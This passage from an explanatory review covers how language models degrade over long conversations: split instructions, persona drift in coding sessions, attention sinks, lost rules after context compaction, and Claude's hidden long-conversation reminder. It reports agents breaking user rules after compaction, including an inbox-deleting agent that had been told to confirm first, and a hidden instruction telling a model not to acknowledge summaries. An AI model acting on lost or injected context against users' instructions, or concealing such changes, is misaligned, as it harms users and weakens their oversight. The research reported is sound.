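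On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, removing the old replies corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Across all tasks, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. This recovered only a small part of the loss, since splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by between 0.137 and 0.224. Scores rose by 0.223 on writing commands to other software but fell by 0.133 on programming, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful.

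Li and colleagues also reran 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B, without changing the old replies, because some of the rescued answers might have come right on any second attempt. The versions with "Acknowledged" scored 0.358 higher than these plain reruns, so chance does not explain the gain there. In a separate test on 264 conversations, they repeated the word until it matched each old reply's length, and the gain was almost the same as with a single "Acknowledged". The content of the old replies therefore seems to have mattered more than their length.

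Early guesses are therefore a cause, but probably not the main one. A model that doesn't guess early still has to piece together an instruction spread over several messages.

### Attempts at repair

Repeating information should help if the problem is that it is scattered, so Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating it on four tasks. In one, the user told the model in a final message that its earlier answers were wrong and listed every requirement again. In the other, each message repeated all the requirements so far and added the next.

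| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Final message repeats everything | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Every message repeats earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |

The final recap recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss, but developers can't know in advance which message will be the last. Repeating the requirements in every message is more practical, but it recovered only 18% of GPT-4o's loss and 31% of GPT-4o-mini's. In both versions, the old wrong answers stayed in the conversation, which may be why a full list of requirements worked much less well than in a fresh conversation.

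A sentence in the system prompt warning that the user might leave things out raised GPT-4o's average by about one point. Making word choice less random did not solve the problem either. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 points to 2.8 when it received the whole instruction at once, but stayed at about 30 in split conversations. Even at that setting, a model can give different replies to the same input, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. The researchers advise users to ask the chatbot to summarize everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that summary.

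Training has worked better. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, taught five small open models to wait or ask for missing facts instead of guessing. They then trained each model to answer at the end of a split conversation as if it had received all the pieces at once. On maths, the models reached 92% to 100% of their original single-message scores. This suggests the loss came largely from a habit rather than a limit on the models' ability. But the training conversations had the same artificial form as the test, so the models might do less well with real users.

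### Newer models and search tools

Laban's team repeated the six tasks in February 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes the new loss as a fall from scores on the list version, whereas the 39% is a fall from the slightly higher scores on the original instruction.

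In September, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) applied the method to models that receive search results before each reply. The study split 750 questions that require several facts to answer across several messages, and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. Scores fell by 11.7% on average. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points out of 100. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, lost only 0.7 points compared with its single-message performance, but its unreliability nearly doubled. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores and lost 5.4 points.

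The ten models include old ones such as GPT-4o-mini, and the questions have short factual answers, so the smaller average loss is not evidence of progress since 2025. With several of the search tools, most of the loss appeared when the researchers put the reworded pieces into a single message, because the tools found fewer of the relevant documents. With BM25, which matches keywords, the score fell almost 12 points at this step and recovered about 5 when the pieces arrived separately and BM25 could search again. Poorer search explains only part of the loss, because the split conversations still scored 11.6 points lower when the tools had found every relevant document in both versions.

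Repeating the information also worked better here than in the original study, but only with some tools. A final recap recovered 92% to 123% of the loss with three tools that pick out names or keywords before searching. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable models.

### A user who rarely objects

The simulated user behaves oddly, which could inflate the loss. It is instructed to be brief, ask no questions and never give the same piece of information twice. Laban and colleagues saw it correct the model only occasionally. A real person would presumably object if the model mentioned a croissant when they had baked cinnamon rolls.

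*PersonaForge* (2026), which analyses real users' sessions with AI agents, searched for phrases typical of complaints about errors and found them in 38.7% of sessions with more than one user message. About 7,000 of these complaints were about lost context, more than three times as many as the next most common kind.

The recap experiment gives some idea of how much correction would help, since its final message rejects the earlier answers and restates every requirement. GPT-4o still recovered only about half of the performance it had lost. An objection at the second message, before later answers had built on a wrong guess, might work better, but the experiment did not test that.

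In other respects, simulated users are easier for chatbots to deal with than people are. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users gave much more positive feedback and were more easily satisfied. For *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), Naous, Laban and colleagues trained a model on real people's messages to ChatGPT and had it play the user in coding and maths conversations. GPT-4o scored 57.4% with this simulator, compared with 74.6% when an ordinary chatbot model played the user. Some of that difference may come from flaws in the simulator. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) shows the same simulator ending a conversation before it has stated all the requirements, so no chatbot could have met them all.

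Laban and colleagues think the 39% loss they found is probably an underestimate, because real users also misunderstand things and give up. They did not measure this, and real users' corrections would reduce the loss. Differences between real and test users therefore make the size of the loss in everyday use uncertain, but they do much less to explain why the models handled the same facts well in a list and badly over several messages.

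## Tests of changing character in long coding sessions

Splitting an instruction over several messages produces wrong answers, but drift can also change a chatbot's manner, making a reserved assistant opinionated or long-winded. Developers train chatbots to respond in a particular character, or persona, and many personas deny having tastes or feelings. When a tester asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for its favourite programming language after a stretch of filler text, it replied that it had no preferences "in the way humans do". When asked halfway through a long coding session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant".

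Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded both answers in *ContextEcho*, while testing whether the persona persists through real work with coding assistants. Most of the team works at the consulting firm Accenture. The paper's first version, in May, used three sessions. The October revision used 57 sessions, donated by 29 people, and withdrew or weakened several of the original conclusions.

### Asking a copy of the conversation

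A question about favourite languages in the middle of a session would become part of the history and could affect later replies. The researchers therefore asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that no answer could influence another. They sent a model the recorded conversation up to a chosen point, added one question, saved the answer and discarded the copy.

The researchers wrote 25 questions about the model's identity, experiences, preferences, relationship with the user and work as a programmer. The main results use only the five about its work as a programmer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 (a firm first-person claim) to 3 (a fully hedged reply) without seeing the preceding conversation.

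The same model also answered the questions after filler text of the same length, divided into turns in the same way. The drift gap is the average score after the filler minus the average score after the real session:

Δ = (1/N) × Σ (Fₚ − Sₚ)

Here N is the number of questions, and Fₚ and Sₚ are the mean scores on question p after the filler and after the session. A positive gap means the model was less reserved after the session. In one side test, Sonnet 4.5 answered each question ten times at a late point in a long session:

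| Question | After filler | After session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite programming language | 2.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Ever debugged a frustrating problem | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Most beautiful kind of code | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ever tired of helping with bugs | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| What it would redesign in itself | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.40 |

The five differences add up to 5.90, so the average gap is 1.18. Half of it comes from the question about debugging. A model that has just read a coding session may say yes to that question because the transcript contains a frustrating bug. That answer would be a fair description of the transcript, but it still counts as drift on the scale.

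### One transcript, 23 models

Ding and colleagues used a Claude Code session with 1,242 user turns for the main comparison. The first version of the paper gave the session's length as 9,643 turns, but that figure counts every message, including each step the assistant took on its own. They tested 23 models from ten organisations, all but one at 12 points in the session. Seventeen models had a gap of at least 0.30, and neither the developer nor the use of reasoning predicted which models these were.

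| Model | After filler | After session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (one point only) | 2.40 | 1.40 | +1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.47 | 0.83 | +0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | +0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A gap near zero can mean that an assistant stayed reserved or that it had little reserve to begin with. Llama 3.3 hedged in both conditions, while Opus 4.1 scored below 1 even after filler.

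The assistant in the transcript was Sonnet 4.5, so nearly all the other models were reading replies they had not written and may have been picking up Claude's tone. In the larger set of sessions, the same model showed about twice the gap with Claude Code transcripts as with transcripts from OpenAI's Codex. This fits that explanation, but the two groups of sessions also differed in other ways. How much each model drifts in its own sessions remains largely untested.

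Newer models vary just as widely. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured a gap of +1.20 for Claude Opus 5, larger than any in the original group. Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of +0.16 and GPT-6 Astra +0.01.

### How much of the session the models read

In most of these tests, the models received only about 30,000 characters of the session, or roughly 7,500 tokens, far too little to fill the context window. Ding and colleagues later ran a check with the complete history, and the gap changed by 0.01 between the start and end of a session, with a margin of error from −0.17 to +0.18.

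The change can also come very early. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single message. Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five messages but reached 0.68 by the twenty-fifth, and Opus 4.1 showed no clear change in the first 1,500. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. "Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since it suggests a slow change that worsens over time.

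The particular history also doesn't seem to matter much. When the researchers shuffled a session or substituted someone else's, the gap stayed about the same. Most likely, a model's manner depends on the kind of text in its context, and a page of someone debugging with a talkative assistant is enough to change it.

Subtracting the filler score is the right way to isolate the effect of coding sessions, but it leaves out part of what a user would notice, because a user compares the chatbot with how it was at the start. In the larger study, which mainly tested Claude Sonnet 5, the gap was 0.165 against filler but 0.684 against an empty conversation. By these figures, about three quarters of the change from a fresh chat also appears after filler with no task in it.

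Compaction, which replaces old text with a summary, does not appear to restore the original manner. Ding and colleagues compared four Claude models before and after five compactions, and the gap grew about as often as it shrank. Over 169 compactions in the 57 sessions, the average change was −0.03. The first comparison is weak because the "after" measurement came 100 messages later. If those messages averaged more than 300 characters, they filled the 30,000-character window by themselves, and the model's input did not include the summary. Still, the result is unsurprising if recent text sets the manner, since more coding follows each summary.

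### How far the judges agree

All these gaps depend on how a language model scores hedging. GPT-5 rescored 190 answers and gave the same score as Sonnet 4.6 on 61% of them and a score within one point on 94%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42, which researchers usually call moderate. The disagreements largely cancelled out, and the average gap was 0.32 with either model's scores.

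Results for single models are less reliable when the sample is small. With five answers per condition, Sonnet 4.6's assessments showed drift in Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5's showed a small change in the opposite direction. With 125 answers per condition, their results were close, at 0.90 and 0.82.

The larger study is harder to interpret. Five judges gave average gaps for Sonnet 5 ranging from −0.12 to +0.17, with a combined estimate of +0.04, about 1% of the scale, so whether that model drifted at all depends on the judge. The differences between models are more reliable, since every judge found more drift in Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Only Sonnet 4.6 judged Opus 5, but the gap it found, 1.20, is several times the spread between the five judges' averages for Sonnet 5.

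### A change of manner with the facts intact

None of the 25 questions is about what happened in the session, so a low score is not evidence of forgetting. Ding and colleagues also asked for plain facts, such as seven times eight and the capital of France. The gap was zero for 21 of 22 models, and missing answers explained the exception. Questions such as "What is your name?" also produced almost no gap. A chatbot that says it loves Python can still know which file it edited two hours ago, and one that calls Ana "Maria" may still have a reserved tone.

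Some changes of manner do interfere with work. In a separate test, the researchers asked for one command on a single line, with no introduction or formatting. Four Claude models complied between 18 and 53 percentage points less often after session text than after filler. Their answers also grew longer, but the increase did not match the size of the drift gap. After text from the main session, Opus 4.1, whose gap was about zero, typically wrote 7.9 times as much as after filler, while Haiku 4.5, which had the largest gap of the four, wrote 2.3 times as much. The drift score is a poor guide to whether a model will stop following an instruction to be brief. The session text had no effect on Sonnet 4.6 in tasks that fixed the exact output, such as a one-word answer.

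The May version also reported that drift could help a model continue work with tools. At 25 points in the session, three models chose the next action, such as opening a file. Before choosing, each model read either about 3,000 tokens of the preceding session or the same amount of text from an unrelated session with a GPT model. Their choices matched the recorded action more closely when they had read the preceding session.

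The October version gives a simpler explanation for the gain, that the real session contained the file names and error messages the model needed. For Sonnet 4.6, the gain was 0.324 when the preceding text concerned the same kind of task and 0.024 when it did not. The benefit is also less certain than it first looked, because the original analysis left out cases where a model failed to produce a usable action. When those cases are counted as zero, the gain is statistically significant for only one of the three models, Kimi K2.6.

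### A reminder of 78 tokens

Ding and colleagues then tried to restore the reserved manner by inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens just before the question. They used it to tell the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no experience of continuity between sessions and no opinions about the user, and to show it an example of a command given without explanation. Nearly every model's score rose close to 3.

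That is less impressive than it sounds. The reminder says that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and the test goes on to ask what code it finds most beautiful. It also raised the scores of models that had not drifted. To separate the wording from the mere interruption, the researchers tried exchanges of the same shape about other subjects, and also repeated the instruction at both ends of the conversation without the example. Sonnet 5 scored as follows on ten sessions:

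| Inserted text | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.54 |
| Short headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder with its example | 2.91 |
| The instruction alone, stated twice | 2.99 |

An exchange about converting kilometres to metres recovered about a third as much as the reminder did, so part of the reminder's effect comes from any brisk, orderly exchange. On a set of stricter formatting tasks, the wording of the inserted exchange made no real difference. Sonnet 5 passed 82% of them with nothing inserted, 90% after the reminder and 89% after the unit conversions.

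The reminder had a lasting effect on the models' answers to questions about themselves. Sonnet 4.5 still got full marks after 20 more exchanges, and in the larger study Sonnet 5 stayed near the top of the scale 100 messages later. By contrast, the effect of restating the session's original goal faded. In four Claude models, the reminder worked slightly better in a user's message than in the system prompt, by 0.15 to 0.43 points, perhaps because recent text carries more weight. Operators can add their own reminders, as Anthropic did in long Claude conversations, but this experiment tested only one wording, written to suit the test.

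### Earlier work on drift

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had found similar changes in much shorter conversations. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, they reported instruction drift, in which a model gradually stops following its initial instructions, within eight rounds. To reduce the drift, they proposed split-softmax, which adjusts the model's attention as it writes. It kept models following their instructions while reducing performance less than two existing methods did. The models they tested are long out of date.

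Dongre, Rossi and colleagues argued in *Drift No More?* (2025) that the decline does not continue indefinitely. In rewriting tasks and simulated conversations with tools, the difference between the model's replies and the intended behaviour levelled off, and reminders made it settle at a lower level. Conversations of eight to ten turns are limited evidence for a claim about much longer ones, but the 57 coding sessions fit it reasonably well, because their gaps appeared early and then stayed roughly flat. Sonnet 4.6 shows the pattern most clearly, with a rise over the first 25 messages and no steady increase after that.

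In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. They recorded activations while models answered as the ordinary assistant and while the models played other characters. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction, the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it indicates how assistant-like its current state is.

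They also used the axis to stop a model's position from falling too far. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum close to the typical position for ordinary assistant replies. If the minimum is 5 and the model's position falls to 2, the software adds 3 along the axis. If the position is 7, it changes nothing. The method had a useful effect only when the software did this at several of the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, at the same time.

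The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes one of their examples, in which Llama 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. The model moved away from the assistant end of the axis over the conversation and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, but capping reduced the harm.

In Lu and colleagues' tests of up to 15 turns, coding kept models within the assistant's normal range. This does not necessarily contradict *ContextEcho*, which measured something different, since a model might state a preference for Python without leaving that range. Ding and colleagues tested the connection in one open model, Qwen3-32B. They pushed its activations back toward the assistant end of the axis, but its answers became no more reserved. But they did this at only one layer, and Lu and colleagues had found that capping needed several, so the result provides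 little evidence about whether the axis governs this kind of drift.

Llama 3.3 70B, which appears in both studies, had almost no drift gap in the coding session but drifted dangerously with the distressed user. A model's steadiness in coding sessions is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in other kinds of conversation, such as long personal ones.

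## What is lost when old text is dropped or summarised

Most of the tests so far measured how well a model used relevant text that was in its input. A product that lets a conversation run past the context limit has to remove text. Engineers use "rolling window" for two different ways of doing this. The running model can discard its stored computations for old tokens, or the product layer can leave old messages out of the next request. Omitted messages are much more likely to affect chatbot users, but an experiment on discarded computations shows how a model can lose access to earlier text and still write fluently.

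### Discarding computations inside the model

As a language model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers for each token: a key, used to score the token's relevance to later tokens, and a value, which holds the content that later tokens use. This store grows with the text and takes up a lot of memory, so an obvious way to save space is to keep only the entries for the last thousand tokens or so.

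In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. When the model kept entries for only the most recent 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 5,158, meaning it could barely predict the text. When it kept entries for the book's first four tokens and the most recent 1,020, perplexity was 5.40.

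Those four tokens mattered for their position rather than their content. When the researchers replaced them with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60. Attention weights must add up to one, so the model has to put attention somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Every later token can draw on the first one, so models learn in training to put surplus attention there. Xiao and colleagues called such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of the parallel attention calculations.

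In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens, a single token gets 75% of the weight. If that token is the first one and the software discards it, the remaining weights must now add up to one, so each becomes about four times as large. The model then mixes in four times as much of the text it had learned almost to ignore, in most of its layers at once.

StreamingLLM, a method that keeps a few early tokens, let several models run stably through four million tokens, but it did not bring back the discarded content. In one test, a model read a stream of short lines and answered questions about earlier ones. With a 2,048-token store, it got 75% right when the answer was 1,840 tokens back and none when it was 2,300 back. Doubling the store only moved the limit, and the model got 68% right at 3,450 tokens and none at 4,600.

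Current models build the sink into the attention formula. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), that model follows OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in adding a learned number, *s*, for each attention calculation:

weight of token *i* = e^(xᵢ) / (e^s + Σ e^(xⱼ))

Here *x* is a token's relevance score, and the sum covers all the tokens in reach. When *s* is large, the weights can add up to almost zero, so the model doesn't have to put surplus attention on any real token. Both models also mix layers that reach only recent tokens with layers that reach the whole input. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) describes how, in gpt-oss, the first token drops out of reach in the short-range layers but stays visible in the others. This design saves computation while still letting the model use the start of the conversation.

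The 2023 collapse ruined the chatbot's sentences too, so it doesn't explain a chatbot that still writes good sentences but has lost the text of chapter two. When old text is missing, the cause is more likely to be in the product layer.

### What products remove and what they bring back

The simplest method is truncation, which leaves out the oldest messages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested a version that keeps only the five latest turns. An instruction from the start of a 100,000-token history survived in at most 0.4% of cases. Some coding tools delete more selectively, keeping the messages but replacing old tool output, such as file contents, with a short placeholder.

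In principle, compaction keeps a trace of everything. Earendil describes how the coding assistant Pi does this. When the history nears the limit, Pi keeps roughly the last 20,000 tokens, or about 5 to 20 turns, word for word. It sends everything older in a separate request for a summary of the goal, the progress and the key decisions. The system prompt for this request tells the model it is a "context summarization assistant" instead of a coding assistant, and a different model can write the summary. Pi then replaces the old turns with the summary. From then on, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, the software sends the model only the compacted version.

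Claude Code summarises the whole conversation. In Anthropic's simulated session, about 14,400 tokens shrink to about 1,700. The summary keeps the user's requests, important pieces of code, errors and their fixes, and unfinished tasks, but omits the full tool output and the intermediate reasoning. The user sees the notice "Conversation compacted" but not the summary.

Notes in files offer some protection. After a compaction, Claude Code reloads the user's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, and the notes Claude has made in earlier sessions. Rules in CLAUDE.md therefore come back word for word, even if the summary drops or changes rules typed into the chat. But a model's own notes can be wrong. *MemGuard* (2026) lists types of false memory, including one in which a user mentions stress at work and the software records that the user has an anxiety disorder.

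Another approach is retrieval, which keeps the full text outside the input and searches it when needed. *BOOKMARKS* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to role-play, because later scenes can't use details that a running summary has dropped. It searches the whole storyline for what the current scene needs and saves the results, so the next search only has to cover the new text.

Keeping the original text available isn't enough by itself. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that saved the full history to a file before each summary and told the model where to find it. On a test of reproducing research papers, this didn't help any of the models, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24, although each setting had only six runs. *When an AI agent runs out of context* (alokrm, 2026) recommends combining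 the methods and keeping current instructions and unfinished tasks in a separate record, but it relies on product documentation and invented examples rather than tests.

### One story through two summaries

Suppose a user and a chatbot have written twenty chapters about Ines, a locksmith, and the product summarised the story after chapter ten and again after chapter twenty. The model writes the second summary from the first summary and chapters eleven to twenty, because the first ten chapters are no longer in its input.

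| Detail | Chapters 1–10 | First summary | Second summary | Chapter 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | Tomas drowned in chapter two | Ines has lost her brother Tomas | Her brother Tomas is missing | Tomas knocks at the door |
| Key | Ines sewed it into her green coat | She has hidden the boathouse key | – | She takes it from a kitchen drawer |
| Injury | A burn left her right hand useless | She has an injured hand | – | She turns the key with her right hand |
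| User's rule | "Don't name the father until I say so" | The father's identity is a secret | Ines wants to know who her father was | The father's name is on a letter |

The first summary contains no errors. It accurately describes the drowned brother as "lost", but the word could also mean that he is missing, and the model no longer has the chapter that would settle it. The summaries drop the key's hiding place because it played no part in the story for ten chapters. When Ines has to open the boathouse, the model has to invent a location for the key, and a kitchen drawer is a likely choice. The most serious loss is the user's rule, because the summaries turn an instruction into a plot point that a good story ought to resolve.

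In stories that Wan and Chen (2026) generated with running summaries for *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, a birth date of 1961 became "approximately 1963" and later 6 February 1963. The final date was wrong but more precise than the original, so a reader could easily mistake it for a detail kept from the earlier text.

Models sometimes admit that information is missing instead of filling the gap. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length, then asked it for twenty of them. It answered eight correctly, said it did not have the other twelve, and made none up. The 40% score is hard to trust, because Sonnet 4.5 got nothing right after much milder compression in the same paper's comparison of several models. But the absence of invented answers is interesting,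 because in another experiment, on project decisions, the model replaced forgotten choices with ordinary defaults and carried on. One of those choices was a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three.

The difference probably arises because a direct question lets the model say that it doesn't know, while writing a scene or a program requires it to supply a key or a number. Nothing in the input indicates that the user has already chosen one.

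Wan and Chen compared running summaries with structured notes on characters, past events and unresolved plot threads. With the notes, the model could also search and correct earlier chapters. In stories of about 10,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 9.2 contradictions per 10,000 words with summaries and 6.4 with notes. GPT-5.6 Luna did about equally well with either, at 6.7 and 6.8. Notes had a clearer advantage in longer stories, up to 100,000 words, where consistency did not noticeably decline. Because the notes came with search and correction, the comparison doesn't show how much the notes alone helped.

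Wan and Chen counted errors only in roughly the last 10,000 words of each story. When a model checked a whole long story, it missed so many contradictions that the apparent error rate fell by about 40% between 20,000 and 50,000 words, and by a similar amount between 50,000 and 100,000. This may partly explain why *ConWriter* found lower error rates in some longer stories.

### Deleting instead of summarising

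For coding, summarising old text may not be worth the trouble. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) gave models 500 real software problems and compared three ways of handling a growing history: leaving it unchanged, blanking tool output older than ten turns, and summarising old turns while keeping the last ten in full. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost of an attempt.

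| Model | Nothing removed | Old tool output blanked | Old turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

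Most of the differences in problems solved are within the margin of error, except for Gemini with reasoning, where summaries did more harm than blanking. Blanking works well because tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in a typical turn, and a model can reopen a file it needs again.

Salle and colleagues repeated the comparison on longer tasks with newer models, and none of the alternatives reliably beat a plain summary. Starting compaction at 380,000 tokens instead of 160,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Some changes harmed particular models. For example, removing old reasoning before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on the research papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but did not hurt Opus 4.6. A fault in Claude Code removed old reasoning in much the same way in spring 2026.

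These results are reassuring for programmers but have little bearing on a long chat, where details such as those of Ines's coat exist only in the conversation. In the tests, the goal was fixed and the work was on disk, so a model could recover most of what a summary left out by rereading its files.

### How often instructions survive

Instructions are in the same position as the coat, because they usually exist nowhere except in the conversation. Estimates of how many survive vary enormously:

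| Study | What had to survive | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One user instruction in a long history | 17% on average |
| Zahn and Chana | 20 project decisions, after one, two and three summaries | 91%, 62%, 46% |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules of a programming task, after one and ten summaries | 69%, 36% |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 instructions from real coding sessions, in the next summary | 81% |

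Wang and colleagues tested mostly small open models and put the instruction in the first message of a 100,000-token history. For the chat version, they joined about 128 separate conversations to make each history, so it was somewhat reasonable for a summariser to treat the opening as part of a finished conversation. Far more instructions survived in shorter histories, up to about 90% at 10,000 tokens. The artificial set-up doesn't fully explain the losses, though, because no method kept more than 28.6% of instructions that came from real software tasks.

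The 81% looks better partly because it includes descriptions of what the user wanted built, which the summaries lost only 6% of the time. They lost 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition, though it may then do the task incorrectly. Losses also varied greatly between models. Of the three programming rules, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 on average, while those of Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

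Models don't always break a rule when it goes missing from their context. In Salle and colleagues' programming tests, cheating began before the first compaction, so the summaries can't have started it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested the connection more directly by giving seven models a rule, such as a spending limit of $100, and later asking for something that would break it. With the full history, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the models broke rules 30% of the time, with rates ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5.

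Other models judged whether the rule had survived in 81 of the compacted histories. None of the 18 that kept it led to a violation, but 40% of the 63 that lost it did. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. Chen deliberately used very short summaries. Raising the limit from 15 words to 300 increased the share of rules that survived from 23% to 88%, so the 30% figure is a poor guide to products that allow longer summaries.

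Compaction mainly increased violations of rules that a model could not have learned in training. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies like the spending limit, but by only 6 points for actions that models are trained to refuse, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction did not affect rules in the system prompt, because the software left the system prompt unchanged.

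The trade press article *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules* (Anand, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose audit traces a compliance failure to "day nine" of an automated job, when the model stopped following a rule in its system prompt. Chen's results suggest that compaction would be an unlikely cause, unless the software summarised the system prompt too.

Wang and colleagues based their own test on an incident that Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported in February 2026. She posted that the AI agent OpenClaw had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. In the test, a model reviewed an inbox under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 of those sessions when sent a message such as "continue", and in 28 of the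 30 the summary omitted the instruction.

The obvious remedy is to keep rules out of the summary and add them back unchanged. In Chen's tests, this took about 47 tokens and eliminated the violations. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) found that it also helped when a program shortened text by deleting words. Restoring the rules that a simple pattern search could find recovered about half the loss. Recovering the rest required labelling the rules beforehand, because some were worded as plain statements rather than commands. However, a model may still break a rule it can read. When Wang's team repeated the instruction right after compaction, the model still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions.

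### Summaries as text the user did not write

In July 2026, Tommy_Medal, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity, reported in *Truncating warnings*, a post on a company forum, that the software might be telling the model not to mention its summaries. The user had stored a note asking Gemini to warn them when the tool cut old text, but no warnings came. When the user asked why, Gemini replied that the software replaces old history with a summary and adds an instruction in capitals that includes the words "DO NOT ACKNOWLEDGE THIS CHECKPOINT MESSAGE".

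The only evidence for this is Gemini's own account. The model may have copied the message from its input, but a model asked to explain a failure may also invent a plausible story. The only reply on the page directs the user to the feedback form and neither confirms nor denies the claim.

If Antigravity assembles the summary on the user's computer, a copy of the request it sends to the model would settle the question. If Google's servers add the summary, outsiders would need Google to publish the text. A weaker test is to ask Gemini for the message in a new, short conversation. If it produced the same text when nothing had been cut, it would probably be making it up. Another weak test is to see whether people who had not read the post get identical wording. That would support the report, though a model that can search the web might find the post.

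Even if the quotation is exact, the instruction may have an ordinary purpose. A model that finds a summary in the middle of a conversation might reply to it as though the user had written it. The instruction would prevent that, but it would also prevent the warning this user had asked for.

Every compaction, disclosed or not, adds text to the model's input that the user did not write, and that text can change the user's request. In one of the inbox sessions, the user asked for suggestions of emails to delete. The summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. Although no one had intended this as a new instruction, the model acted on it and deleted ten emails.

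A summary that the product does not display is a backend injection, even if the product notifies the user that compaction took place. Pi stores its summaries as plain text in the session, so users can check whether a rule is still there. The notice in Claude Code's terminal shows only that the old text has been replaced.

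## Claude's long-conversation reminder

Compaction adds text to the model's input because the conversation has outgrown the window, but Anthropic also adds text to long chats with Claude to keep the model following its instructions. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) contains the prompts used in Claude's website and phone apps. The one for Claude Opus 4.7, dated 16 April 2026, describes a "long_conversation_reminder", which "exists to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations" and is "added to the end of the person's message by Anthropic". The prompt instructs Claude to follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise continue normally.

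Claude's long-conversation reminder is the clearest confirmed case of a backend injection tied to conversation length. Anthropic discloses that the reminder exists, but the prompt doesn't specify how long a conversation must be before it starts, and users don't see it in their sent messages.

### What Anthropic has published

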